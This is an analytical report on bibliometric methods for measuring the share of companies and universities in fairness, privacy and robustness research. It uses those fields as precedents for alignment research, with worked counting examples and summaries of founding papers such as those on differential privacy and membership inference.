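# Adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy research as comparison cases for who writes alignment research

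## How is the share of research written by companies counted?

Researchers in adversarial robustness, fairness and privacy study how AI systems fail under attack, how they treat different groups of people, and what they reveal about individuals. All three fields are close to alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Funders, universities and governments currently have to guess whether companies or universities will write most alignment research. The three fields are useful precedents because they have a longer publication record.

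Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models but write a much smaller share of the papers. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey from the Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, companies working with universities produced five, and a university produced one. In the same survey, academia accounts for 68.1% of the AI publications of 2024 and industry for 11.5%. Industry's share is more than a third if every paper with a company author counts. Both figures are defensible, and much of the difference between them comes from how people count.

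### Who counts as industry, and what counts as the field

A *sector* is the kind of institution an author works for: a university, a company, a nonprofit or a government body. *Industry* means all companies, whether or not they train large models. *Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example), are a small part of industry, and a very small part at some venues. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) examined 20,549 papers published from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences. Microsoft Research Asia wrote the most joint papers with universities (612), followed by Alibaba (544). Google wrote 57. A high industry share at such a venue is therefore weak evidence about what frontier developers publish.

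Nonprofits and government bodies are harder to classify, because many counts have only two categories, academia and industry. Yamauchi and Katsurai use a public registry that sorts institutions into eight types. They count "Company" as industry and the other seven types, including nonprofits and government agencies, as academia. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, use email domains when an affiliation is unclear. They count government and military domains as academia and .com and .ai domains as industry, and leave some .org domains as unknown. An independent safety nonprofit could therefore be counted as academic in one dataset and left out of the other. Since nonprofits do a fair amount of alignment research, a table with only "academic" and "industry" columns may misclassify or omit some of it.

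The fields need definitions too.

*Adversarial robustness* is the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, and of defences against them. In the textbook example, an image classifier mistakes one animal for another because someone has changed the photograph in ways too small for a person to notice. A more recent example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do something it would otherwise refuse to do.

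*Fairness research* is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to measure and correct unequal treatment. For example, a paper might test whether face recognition software makes more errors on darker-skinned women, or compare competing mathematical definitions of a fair lending decision.

*Privacy research* here means the study of what models and datasets reveal about individuals and how to limit it. For instance, researchers ask whether an attacker can tell that a given patient's record was in the training data. They also develop techniques such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record changes the result much.

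Several counts use the wider category of *responsible AI research* instead of counting these fields separately. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines it as work on the ethical and societal implications of AI, including fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and ethics. Figures for responsible AI are therefore decent evidence about fairness, weaker evidence about privacy, and almost no evidence about adversarial robustness.

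*Alignment research* includes training models on human feedback, working out what a model is computing from its internals (interpretability), and testing models for deception. It has no sharp boundary with the comparison fields. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 count posted on the forum LessWrong, covers 2,328 AI safety papers at three machine learning conferences. Of these, 298 are on adversarial robustness and 286 are on red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. These two closely related topics make up a quarter of the count, so a comparison of robustness with the AI safety total includes some of the same papers on both sides.

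### Five rules, and five invented papers

Papers with both university and company authors, or *mixed papers*, make the share hard to count. People agree on how to count a paper by three professors, but they disagree once a company researcher is added as a coauthor.

Most published figures are *any-industry shares*, meaning the percentage of papers with at least one author at a company. Ahmed and colleagues use this rule for their conference counts. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) also use it in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, for which a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The rule is simple to apply, and it gives companies full credit for papers written jointly with universities. For example, Coakley and colleagues label as "industry" a paper on gaze tracking whose authors work at Beihang University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft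 Research.

The *industry-only share* is the percentage of papers whose authors all work at companies. It is usually far lower than the share with at least one company author. Coakley and colleagues developed their method on 400 hand-labelled AAAI and IJCAI papers from 2013 to 2016. Of these, 69 (17%) had at least one company author, and 11 (under 3%) had only company authors. They dropped the separate industry-only category because 11 papers were too few to test the language model on.

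An *author-weighted share* splits each paper among its authors. Ahmed and colleagues give every author of a paper an equal part, then count the fraction of that author's affiliations that are companies:

AWA = (1/n) × Σ (âᵢ / aᵢ)

Here AWA is the share of one paper credited to companies, n is the number of authors, aᵢ is the number of affiliations that author i lists, âᵢ is the number of those that are companies, and the sum runs over all n authors. A paper with four authors, one of them at a company, counts as a quarter of a company paper. Giving every author equal weight is crude, since the first author of a machine learning paper has usually done much more of the work than the sixth.

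The *lead-organisation* rule is an attempt to deal with that. A person or a language model judges which organisation led the work and assigns it the whole paper. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind leads 42 papers but has an author on 107. The judgement is open to bias, and in this case the classification favoured non-corporate organisations, so company shares under this version of the rule are too low. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, was credited with leading some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not given the same leniency. Fellowship programmes, which pay junior researchers to work under a mentor, could be credited even when they appeared only in the acknowledgements.

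*Citation weighting* is an adjustment that can go on top of any of these rules. Ahmed and colleagues divide a paper's citations c by its age, so that older papers do not win simply by having been around longer:

w = c / (current year − publication year + 1)

They then add up w across all of a firm's or university's papers. The adjustment matters because AI articles involving private companies receive about twice as many citations as the rest, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which draws on earlier work by Klinger and colleagues.

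An invented set of five papers, counted in 2026, makes the differences concrete.

| Paper | Authors | Led by | Year | Citations | Company part (AWA) | Citation weight (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, all at universities | University | 2024 | 9 | 0 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 |
| B | 5, all at universities | University | 2025 | 4 | 0 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| C | 10: nine at universities, one at a company | University | 2023 | 40 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | 40 ÷ 4 = 10 |
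| D | 4: two at universities, one at a company, one with a post at each | Company | 2024 | 12 | 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 |
| E | 2, both at a company | Company | 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |

The citation weights add up to 20. Dividing the companies' part by the total gives these shares:

| Rule | Company share, each paper equal | Company share, weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Any-industry | 3 of 5 = 60% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
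| Lead organisation | 2 of 5 = 40% | 5 of 20 = 25% |
| Author-weighted | 1.475 of 5 = 29.5% | 3.5 of 20 = 17.5% |
| Industry-only | 1 of 5 = 20% | 1 of 20 = 5% |

The share of research credited to companies ranges from 5% to 75% depending on the counting method, mostly because of Paper C. It is the most cited of the five papers, and one of its ten authors works at a company. The any-industry rule therefore gives its full weight to companies, while the lead-organisation rule gives them none of it. The five papers are invented and make citation weighting look better than real data would, but highly cited papers by a large university team with one collaborator at a well-known lab are fairly common.

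The author-weighted share comes closest to measuring who does the labour of writing a field's papers, but few people publish it. Most comparisons between fields therefore have to use any-industry shares, which is tolerable as long as they are used for both fields.

The any-industry share is also hard to compare over time because it tends to rise as teams grow, even if companies employ the same fraction of all authors. Suppose one author in ten works at a company and teams form at random. A paper with k authors then has at least one company author with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 34% for a team of four and 47% for a team of six. Maganur and Kejriwal find that the average number of authors per AI paper rose from 4.4 in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025.

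Larger teams are more likely to include a company author by chance, but this effect is weaker in practice because real teams do not form at random. If a fraction pA of authors is academic and the rest, pI, works at companies, the chance that a random team of k contains both kinds is 1 − (1 − pA)^k − (1 − pI)^k. Maganur and Kejriwal compare this figure with the observed proportion of mixed papers and find that, in a typical month, mixed papers are between 0.23 and 0.37 times as common as they would be if teams formed at random. Still, when teams are growing, a rise in the share of papers with any industry author is poor evidence that companies are doing more of the work.

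### Two jobs, no job listed, and the choice of venue

Many AI researchers hold a university post and a company post at once. If a professor who spends one day a week at a company writes a paper with three students and lists both affiliations, the paper counts in full towards the any-industry share, but the author-weighted formula attributes only one eighth of it to the company. A company team's paper can also drop out of the industry-only column because its senior member keeps an honorary professorship. Yamauchi and Katsurai count affiliations rather than people, so a single author with two jobs is enough to make a paper mixed. The results therefore depend heavily on which affiliations authors choose to list.

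The data often lack affiliations. Yamauchi and Katsurai avoided the usual publisher databases, which omit or misrecord papers from AAAI and IJCAI, and extracted affiliations from the PDFs. Three automatic methods still disagreed about 1,842 institutions, and four people spent about 35 hours resolving those by hand. Few other counts check affiliations this carefully. Stanford HAI leaves papers with unknown affiliations out of its breakdown by sector. In its breakdown by country, which uses the same kind of affiliation data, unknowns make up 39% of the 2024 publications. The 11.5% figure for industry is therefore probably a share of only about six in ten papers.

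Leaving out the unknowns is harmless if they resemble the papers that remain. There is no general reason why they should.

The choice of venues matters at least as much. Stanford HAI's figure covers about 258,000 publications worldwide, most of them in journals. Company researchers concentrate on a few prestigious conferences, so counting only those gives a much higher share. A small field can also have little effect on the overall share. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers at ten venues between 2020 and 2025, of which 1,708, or 2.5%, come from the conferences on ethics and society. If 37% of the papers at the other venues had a company author and none of the papers at the ethics venues did, the pooled share would still be 36%.

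Ahmed and colleagues measured companies' share in two samples. The first was 851 papers from three specialist conferences on responsible AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The second was 36,022 papers found by searching journals and conferences of every rank for more than 170 keywords that experts had suggested. Companies' share was lower in the keyword sample than in the conference sample. However, keyword searches introduce their own errors. A search for "fairness" also returns a paper on proportional fairness in WiFi networks, which is about sharing bandwidth between devices.

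### The baseline: who writes AI papers in general

The company share in each comparison field is hard to interpret without a figure for AI as a whole. The longest series comes from Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in a 2023 article in *Science* that MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy announced in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. By their count, the share of papers at leading AI conferences that had at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In the later study by Ahmed and colleagues, a similar series for ten leading conferences rises from 29% in 2018 to 37% in 2022. The two series do not quite match, so a difference of a few points should not be treated as meaningful.

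That rise seems to have stopped. At the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined, the share of empirical papers with any industry author peaked somewhere between 2018 and 2021, then declined notably up to 2024. The proportion of mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI grew until 2020 or 2021 and has fallen since. Industry's count in Stanford HAI's list of each year's 100 most-cited AI publications also fell, from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That count understates companies' involvement because it leaves out papers they wrote with universities. Google alone had an author on seven of the 100 in 2024.

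The most recent large count is Maganur and Kejriwal's. They collected papers in the cs.AI category of arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before or alongside peer review, and had a language model classify the affiliations. In a check on 100 papers it got 93 right. For 2025 they count 18,335 academic papers, 2,594 industry papers, 7,441 mixed papers and 16,462 unknown ones. The any-industry share of the papers they could classify follows directly:

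(2,594 + 7,441) ÷ (18,335 + 2,594 + 7,441) = 10,035 ÷ 28,370 = 35.4%

The same sum for 2021 gives 3,257 ÷ 8,498, or 38.3%. On the face of it, companies lost three points in four years.

There are enough unknown papers to overturn that. If none of the unknown papers of 2025 had a company author, the share would be 10,035 of all 44,832 papers, or 22%. If all of them did, it would be 59%. Neither extreme is plausible. To narrow the range, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. The last column below is calculated from their adjusted counts.

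| Year | Papers with unknown affiliation | Any-industry share of classified papers | Lowest possible | Highest possible | After the hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 32% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 58.1% | 35.6% |
| 2022 | 30% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 57.1% | 35.5% |
| 2023 | 28% | 37.4% | 26.7% | 55.2% | 31.9% |
| 2024 | 29% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 54.5% | 35.1% |
| 2025 | 37% | 35.4% | 22.4% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

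The fall from 2021 to 2025 disappears after the check because the mix of unknown papers changed. In the 2021 sample, 30% of them had a company author, a lower share than among the classified papers. In the 2025 sample, 38% did, which was slightly higher than among the classified papers. But the samples of 50 papers are small. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way for the 2021 figure and five for the 2025 figure, and the dip in 2023 may be due to chance. The data for December 2025 are also incomplete, with only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000, whereas mixed papers usually make up 15% to 25% of the total in other months. The share appears to be roughly 35%, and these data can't establish a trend in either direction.

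Other counting rules give different baselines for the same classified papers from 2025. The industry-only share is 9%. The author-weighted share is about 22%, assuming that authors on mixed papers are split evenly between the sectors, as Maganur and Kejriwal assume elsewhere in their analysis. It is therefore normal for companies to write about a tenth of a field's papers alone and to contribute to about a third.

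Universities write most AI papers, even though companies dominate model development. Nearly two thirds of the classified cs.AI papers of 2025 have no company author, although "academic" in this dataset includes government laboratories. This partly explains the opening puzzle, because the pattern is not peculiar to fairness, privacy or robustness. If universities write 65% of the papers in one of these fields, that share is typical of AI as a whole.

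A comparison field is distinctive only if its company share, or the trend in that share, differs from this baseline. The difference has to be larger than the several points by which unknown affiliations can shift the share, and both figures have to use the same counting rule and the same kind of venue. For example, an any-industry share of 20% at a specialist conference should be compared with the 37% at the large AI conferences, which makes it look low, rather than with Stanford HAI's 11.5%, which would make it look high. Trends are somewhat more reliable, because a flaw that stays constant from year to year cancels out. Ahmed and colleagues' finding that companies' share stayed flat in responsible AI while it rose in AI generally is therefore stronger evidence than the share in any single year.

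## Who writes fairness research?

University researchers write most fairness research. About a fifth of the papers at the field's specialist conferences have a company author, and that share stayed level from 2018 to 2022 while companies' share of AI papers in general rose. But company researchers helped found the field and helped write half of its most cited papers.

### Company authors in the founding papers

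Fairness research took shape as lenders, employers and courts began to rely on predictions from software. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should get similar treatment. In their framework a classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and for any two people x and y it has to satisfy

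D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, and D measures how different their chances are. With the simplest choice of D, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points. The hard part is agreeing on d. The paper suggests that a regulator might set it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

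"Fairness Through Awareness" has five authors, three of whom worked at companies: Cynthia Dwork and Omer Reingold at Microsoft Research and Moritz Hardt at IBM Research. The other two worked at the University of Toronto and did part of the work while visiting Microsoft. Even so, the paper's framework does not assume that the company making the decisions is trustworthy.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compared groups instead of individuals. They rejected *demographic parity*, which requires a lender to approve the same proportion of each group. Their alternative, *equal opportunity*, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

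Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it, and A is the applicant's group. A stricter condition, *equalized odds*, also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those 120 people. The approval rates are 80% and 40%, which violates demographic parity but satisfies both of the newer conditions. Anyone who has the decisions, the outcomes and the group labels can check these conditions without seeing how the model works. The title page of the paper's October 2016 version lists the three authors without their employers, so it doesn't show which sectors they worked in.

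In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They found that accuracy differed substantially by gender and skin tone, with an error rate of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Both papers with stated affiliations count as company papers under the any-industry rule, and their author-weighted industry shares are 60% and 50%. But a few famous papers like these are a poor guide to who writes the rest of fairness research.

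*Gender Shades* appeared in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now called FAccT, which became the field's main venue. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) labelled the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. Some papers received several labels; 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with transparency and 26% with accountability. FAccT's company share is therefore fairly direct evidence about fairness research. FAccT is also less focused on computer science than the general AI conferences, with about 30% of its papers in the humanities, social sciences or arts and about 10% in law. The three existing datasets that FAccT authors used most were all public and covered income, criminal reoffending and credit.

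### A level share in a rising field

Most of what is known about which sectors produce research in this field comes from Ahmed and colleagues. They classified author affiliations at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO by hand and compared the results with ten general AI conferences and with their keyword sample. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

| Sample | Papers | Any-industry share, year by year | Any-industry share, all years together |
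|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general AI conferences, 2018–2022 | 63,526 | Rose from 29% to 37% | – |
| FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, 2018–2022 | 851 | About 20% to 23% | 18.8% |
| Keyword sample, 2010–2022 | 36,022 | About 15% or less | 9.2% |

The figures for the specialist conferences are slightly inconsistent. The yearly shares are all between 20% and 23%, so they cannot average 18.8% (160 of 851 papers), and Ahmed and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It is small compared with the gap between the specialist and general conferences, which was six to nine percentage points in 2018 and 14 to 17 in 2022.

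At least 111 of the 160 papers with a company author also had a university author. Of all 851 papers, 802 had a university author, so at most 49 (under 6%) had only company authors.

Team size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Papers in law and philosophy tend to have fewer authors than papers in machine learning, which by itself lowers the share with at least one industry author. But Ahmed and colleagues find that under the author-weighted rule, too, companies' share of general AI papers doubled while their share of responsible AI papers hardly changed.

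Companies' share of responsible AI papers at the ten big general machine learning conferences was also roughly level in recent years, which suggests that companies did not move their fairness work there instead. Ahmed and colleagues found 1,311 such papers among the 106,012 that these conferences published from 2010 to 2022.

The keyword sample is a looser measure of fairness research, because its search terms include "carbon footprint" and "intellectual property" as well as "racial bias" and "fairness metrics". It also covers journals, where the shortfall in company work on responsible AI is larger than at conferences.

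The 2022 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which Ahmed and colleagues cite, reported that the number of papers with company authors at leading responsible AI conferences had increased by 71% in a year. That is consistent with companies' share of papers staying level, because the number of company papers can rise as the conferences grow.

The series ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ahmed and colleagues mention in a footnote that FAccT 2023 showed a similar pattern but give no figures. By then, several technology companies had cut their responsible AI teams. The flat trend covers only five years, and extending it to 2026 would be guesswork.

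### Most firms publish nothing on the subject

Ahmed and colleagues also started with organisations. They collected 679,919 papers from 1,771 firms that hold at least one AI patent, and 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading American universities. The papers covered every subject and dated from 2010 to 2022. They then searched these for papers on responsible AI.

For this they trained a classifier on 7,355 papers, 930 of them about responsible AI. It combines two models. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific articles, scores the abstract. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, scores the title and the name of the journal or conference. A paper counts as responsible AI if

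0.7 × SciBERT score + 0.3 × XGBoost score > 0.5

The researchers checked the classifier's labels on 500 papers by hand and found that 92.4% were correct. Accuracy is a weak test here, because responsible AI papers are rare and a classifier that never flagged any would also be right about most papers. A more serious worry is that most of the positive examples came from the three specialist conferences, where universities dominate, so the classifier could miss company work on other topics or in another style. Reassuringly, a keyword search and a separate classification by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash both showed the same gap between the sectors.

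Of the 519 firms that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. Many of these firms publish very little AI research of any kind, which makes the low share less damning. Ahmed and colleagues use a reference rate of one responsible AI paper for every 40 other AI papers. At that rate, a firm with ten AI papers would have only about a 22% chance of having at least one on responsible AI.

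The 100 firms with the most AI papers are also a varied group. They include Exxon Mobil, Halliburton and Ford, and a few organisations that are not ordinary companies, such as Sandia National Laboratories. An oil services company like Halliburton would have little reason to publish research on fair lending. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 100.

Those 100 firms and the 100 universities published similar amounts of AI research, but the firms on average published less on responsible AI. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities. The low company average therefore comes at least partly from the many firms that publish little on responsible AI, and it understates the rates of the few large laboratories that publish more.

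Ahmed and colleagues also count more than 250 firms at each general conference, compared with 33 at FAccT, 28 at AIES and six at EAAMO. The comparison adds little, because the general conferences are many times larger and would attract more firms anyway.

Companies also contribute to fairness research through software and unpublished internal work, little or none of which shows up in a count of papers. IBM, for example, released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness and methods for reducing bias.

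### Mentioning fairness and writing about it

An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion about companies. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, three of the largest machine learning conferences. They identified sectors from the institution names at the top of each paper, then searched for nine terms or word stems related to social impact, including "fairn", "accountab", "transpar", "privacy", "security" and "ethic".

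Papers with only company authors were 3.1 percentage points less likely to contain one of these terms than papers with only university authors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.0 points, so the difference is barely significant. Mixed papers were almost exactly as likely to contain a term as university papers. Hagendorff and Meding concluded that academia's supposed ethical "superiority" does not hold up.

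The sorting by sector was rough. The list of company names includes Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian nonprofit, but leaves out OpenAI. Such errors could hide a modest difference between the sectors, but probably not a large one.

If companies and universities use the terms equally often, companies' share of the papers containing them must equal their share of all papers at those conferences. But Ahmed and colleagues find that companies' share of responsible AI papers is well below their share of AI papers. Both findings can be right because the two teams counted different things.

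Hagendorff and Meding counted any paper that contained one of their search terms, even if only in the bibliography. A paper on image recognition qualifies if it cites one article with "fairness" in the title. A paper about photographing transparent glass also qualifies, because the search term "transpar" matches any word that contains it. Ahmed and colleagues counted papers that are about responsible AI or that appeared at a conference devoted to it.

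Counting papers that mention fairness can give very different results from counting papers about fairness. In an invented example, companies write 1,000 papers at a conference and universities write 3,000, and a fifth of each group's papers mention fairness. The sectors look the same by that measure. But if ten of the company papers and 60 of the university papers are about fairness, companies write 25% of all the papers and only 14% of those on fairness.

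Hagendorff and Meding also covered only general conferences, so they left out FAccT and AIES, where university researchers publish much of their fairness work. This probably matters less than the difference in definition, since Ahmed and colleagues found that the company share in responsible AI was flat at the general conferences as well. The dates also help reconcile the results, because Hagendorff and Meding's data end in 2019, before most of the gap opened.

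Most likely, company researchers mention fairness about as often as academics do but less often make it the subject of a paper. Only papers about fairness are relevant to who writes fairness research.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Companies have a larger share of the most cited papers than of papers overall. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers from the three specialist conferences. Half had a company author, and six had only company authors. Ten had a Google author and nine had a Microsoft author. Of all 851 papers, 160 had a company author, so about 16% of company papers made the top 50, compared with under 4% of the rest.

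Much of this advantage is not specific to fairness. Hagendorff and Meding's statistical model implies that company-only papers at the general conferences get about 2.7 times as many citations as university-only papers from the same conference and year, and that mixed papers get about 1.7 times as many.

It is unclear how much of the difference reflects better research. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that firms may publish only their best work. Hagendorff and Meding point out that companies hire already successful academics, who would probably have been well cited anywhere. Neither team could separate these effects from a real advantage of doing research at a company.

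Some people in the field think companies have too much influence over it. Laufer and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers. Of the 60 who replied, some criticised the conference's ties to industry, and one wanted more care over giving key positions to researchers from big technology companies. With a response rate of 6.5%, the survey shows that the worry exists but not how common it is. The company share of about a fifth doesn't resolve the worry, because the same companies contributed to half of the most cited papers.

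Responsible AI research has influenced other researchers but has had little visible influence on inventions. Ahmed and colleagues found that American patents cited 88 company papers and 396 university papers on responsible AI, compared with 7,532 and 15,236 on other AI topics. Part of this gap arises because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. Patents are also slow to cite new research, and firms cannot always patent a better way of measuring bias.

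### Companies prefer the technical topics

Ahmed and colleagues compared the topics of 10,408 responsible AI papers that had only university authors with those of 391 that had only company authors. They used several methods to group the abstracts by vocabulary.

The company papers concentrate on bias, explainable AI, human-AI interaction and algorithmic fairness. University researchers also write a lot about bias, but they give more attention to ethical and moral questions and to inequality. Both sectors write about privacy and data governance. The pattern held in a random sample of 400 university papers, so the larger number of university papers does not explain it.

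Ahmed and colleagues also argue that companies cover fewer topics and take them up later than universities do, but the evidence for this is weaker. At the specialist conferences, company-only papers covered four of ten topics in 2018 and seven by 2022, while university papers went from eight to ten. But there were at most 49 company-only papers in those five years, or about ten a year, which limits how many topics they could cover. Ahmed and colleagues are also inconsistent about the trend, describing company research as becoming more concentrated in their main text but as broadening in their appendix.

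Algorithmic fairness is one of the subjects on which companies concentrate, so they may well write more than the headline figure of a fifth of the technical work on fairness, and less than a fifth of the ethical and legal work. However, the phrase "fairness metrics" is less common in company abstracts at the specialist conferences, which is some evidence against this. Ahmed and colleagues do not give the company share for each topic, which would settle the question. Because alignment research is mostly technical, a fifth may be too low an estimate of the share that companies write.

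## Who writes privacy research?

Universities probably write most privacy research too, but there is much less evidence than for fairness. No one appears to have published a count of privacy papers by sector. At the field's specialist conference, about 17% of the papers from 2025 and 2026 have a company author. Authorship also depends on the kind of work. Company researchers helped write founding papers on mathematical guarantees of privacy, while universities and nonprofits write nearly all the studies of how companies handle personal data.

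### Guarantees that need a proof

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical promise about a computation, such as publishing a hospital's statistics or training a model on its records. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain patient's record. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

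Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger promise. Suppose that if the patient's record is left out, an insurer who sees the results has a 4% chance of raising the patient's premium. If ε is 0.1, including the record can raise that chance to 4.4% at most, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. If ε is 1, the maximum is 10.9%. If ε is 5, it is above 99%, so the promise gives almost no protection.

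Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006) and showed how to satisfy it by adding random noise. Instead of the true count c, the hospital publishes a number x drawn with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|). Adding or removing one patient changes c by at most one, so it changes the density at any x by a factor of at most e^ε, as the inequality requires. With ε at 0.1, the published count is off by ten on average, which is a serious error for a ward of 20 patients but trivial for a city.

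This work needed a good definition and a proof, but no company data. Even so, two of the four authors worked at Microsoft Research. The other two were at Ben-Gurion University and the Weizmann Institute.

Neural networks are harder to protect because training goes over the same records many times. Abadi, Chu and colleagues addressed this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In ordinary training, each example yields a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. Their method shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise scaled to that length, and then updates the model. The length limit caps one person's influence, and the noise hides what remains. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the inequality above because it allows a tiny probability of failure.

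All seven authors did that work at Google. But they tested the method on small image classifiers trained on public datasets, and a university group could have run those tests on its own machines. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same method of clipping gradients and adding Gaussian noise, and none of its authors works at a company.

Inside access matters more for checking whether a company has kept its privacy promise. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues explain in *Confidential-DPproof* that attacking a finished model can only establish a lower bound on the privacy loss, so an auditor can show that a claimed ε is too low but can't confirm that it is right. For a tighter estimate, the company would have to hand over some of the training data and the intermediate updates. Shamsabadi and colleagues propose generating a cryptographic certificate during training instead.

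### Attacks that need a model

Other researchers test what a trained model reveals about its training data. A *membership inference* attack checks whether someone's record was in that data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a particular disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), by Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, showed that an attacker can tell whether a record was in a model's training data, because models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones. None of the four authors worked at a company. They needed only small models, and trained some of them through paid services that Google and Amazon offered to any customer.

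An attacker can also try to recover the training data. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including people's contact details. Seven of the 12 authors worked at Google, OpenAI or Apple, and the rest worked at universities. OpenAI had already released GPT-2's parameters, so outsiders could have run the attack, but the company helped confirm the results by checking the recovered passages against its training data.

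University researchers can do much of this work if they have a good enough model to attack. They depend on companies for models that are too expensive for universities to train, and for the ground truth about those models' training data.

### Studies that need a company's product

The third strand is research on what companies do with personal data. Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton sent an automated browser to a million popular websites for *Online Tracking* (2016) and recorded which other companies could follow visitors from site to site. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues ran 5,855 children's Android apps for *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018) and found that most potentially violated American children's privacy law. The researchers on both papers worked at universities or nonprofit research institutes.

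Both teams needed a company's product but not the company's permission. Anyone can visit a website or install an app and record the data that leaves the device. Outside researchers mostly can't find out what happens to the data after it reaches a company's servers. Employees could study that, but a company has little reason to publish evidence that it may have broken the law.

### Counting papers at the specialist conference

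The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium is the field's specialist conference, and its lists of accepted papers give nearly every author's affiliation. PETS (2025) lists 169 papers and PETS (2026) lists 160, enough for a rough count by hand.

In the count below, a paper has a company author if any author lists a company, even as a second affiliation. It is industry-only if every author lists a company first. Nonprofits, government laboratories and authors who call themselves independent do not count as industry. The author-weighted share uses Ahmed and colleagues' formula. The last column gives the 2025 figures for AI papers in general, from Maganur and Kejriwal's data.

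| | PETS, 2025 | PETS, 2026 | Both years | AI papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 169 | 160 | 329 | 28,370 |
| Any company author | 34 (20%) | 22 (14%) | 56 (17%) | 35% |
| Only company authors | 5 (3%) | 4 (2.5%) | 9 (3%) | 9% |
| Author-weighted share | 9% | 6% | 8% | about 22% |

Some of the classifications are debatable. Five papers from 2025 are linked to a company only through an author's second affiliation, including one whose four authors all list a university first and Google second. Another paper has an author from CableLabs, a nonprofit laboratory funded by cable companies, and one has two "independent" authors. The 2025 share ranges from 17% to 21%, depending on how these cases are classified. For 2026, the doubtful cases are two second affiliations, the nonprofit Let's Encrypt and a project called ZK Email, and the range is 12.5% to 15%. One of the five industry-only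 papers from 2025 is also debatable because one author lists both Columbia University and Google.

The fall between the two years may be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the underlying share had stayed the same. One researcher, who lists both the Technical University of Munich and BMW as affiliations, is an author on three of the 34 company papers from 2025.

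The evidence for a low industry share is stronger than the evidence for a decline, because the share is low under every counting rule. Company researchers contribute to about one paper in six, usually with academic coauthors. That share is close to the 18.8% that Ahmed and colleagues found at the three responsible AI conferences.

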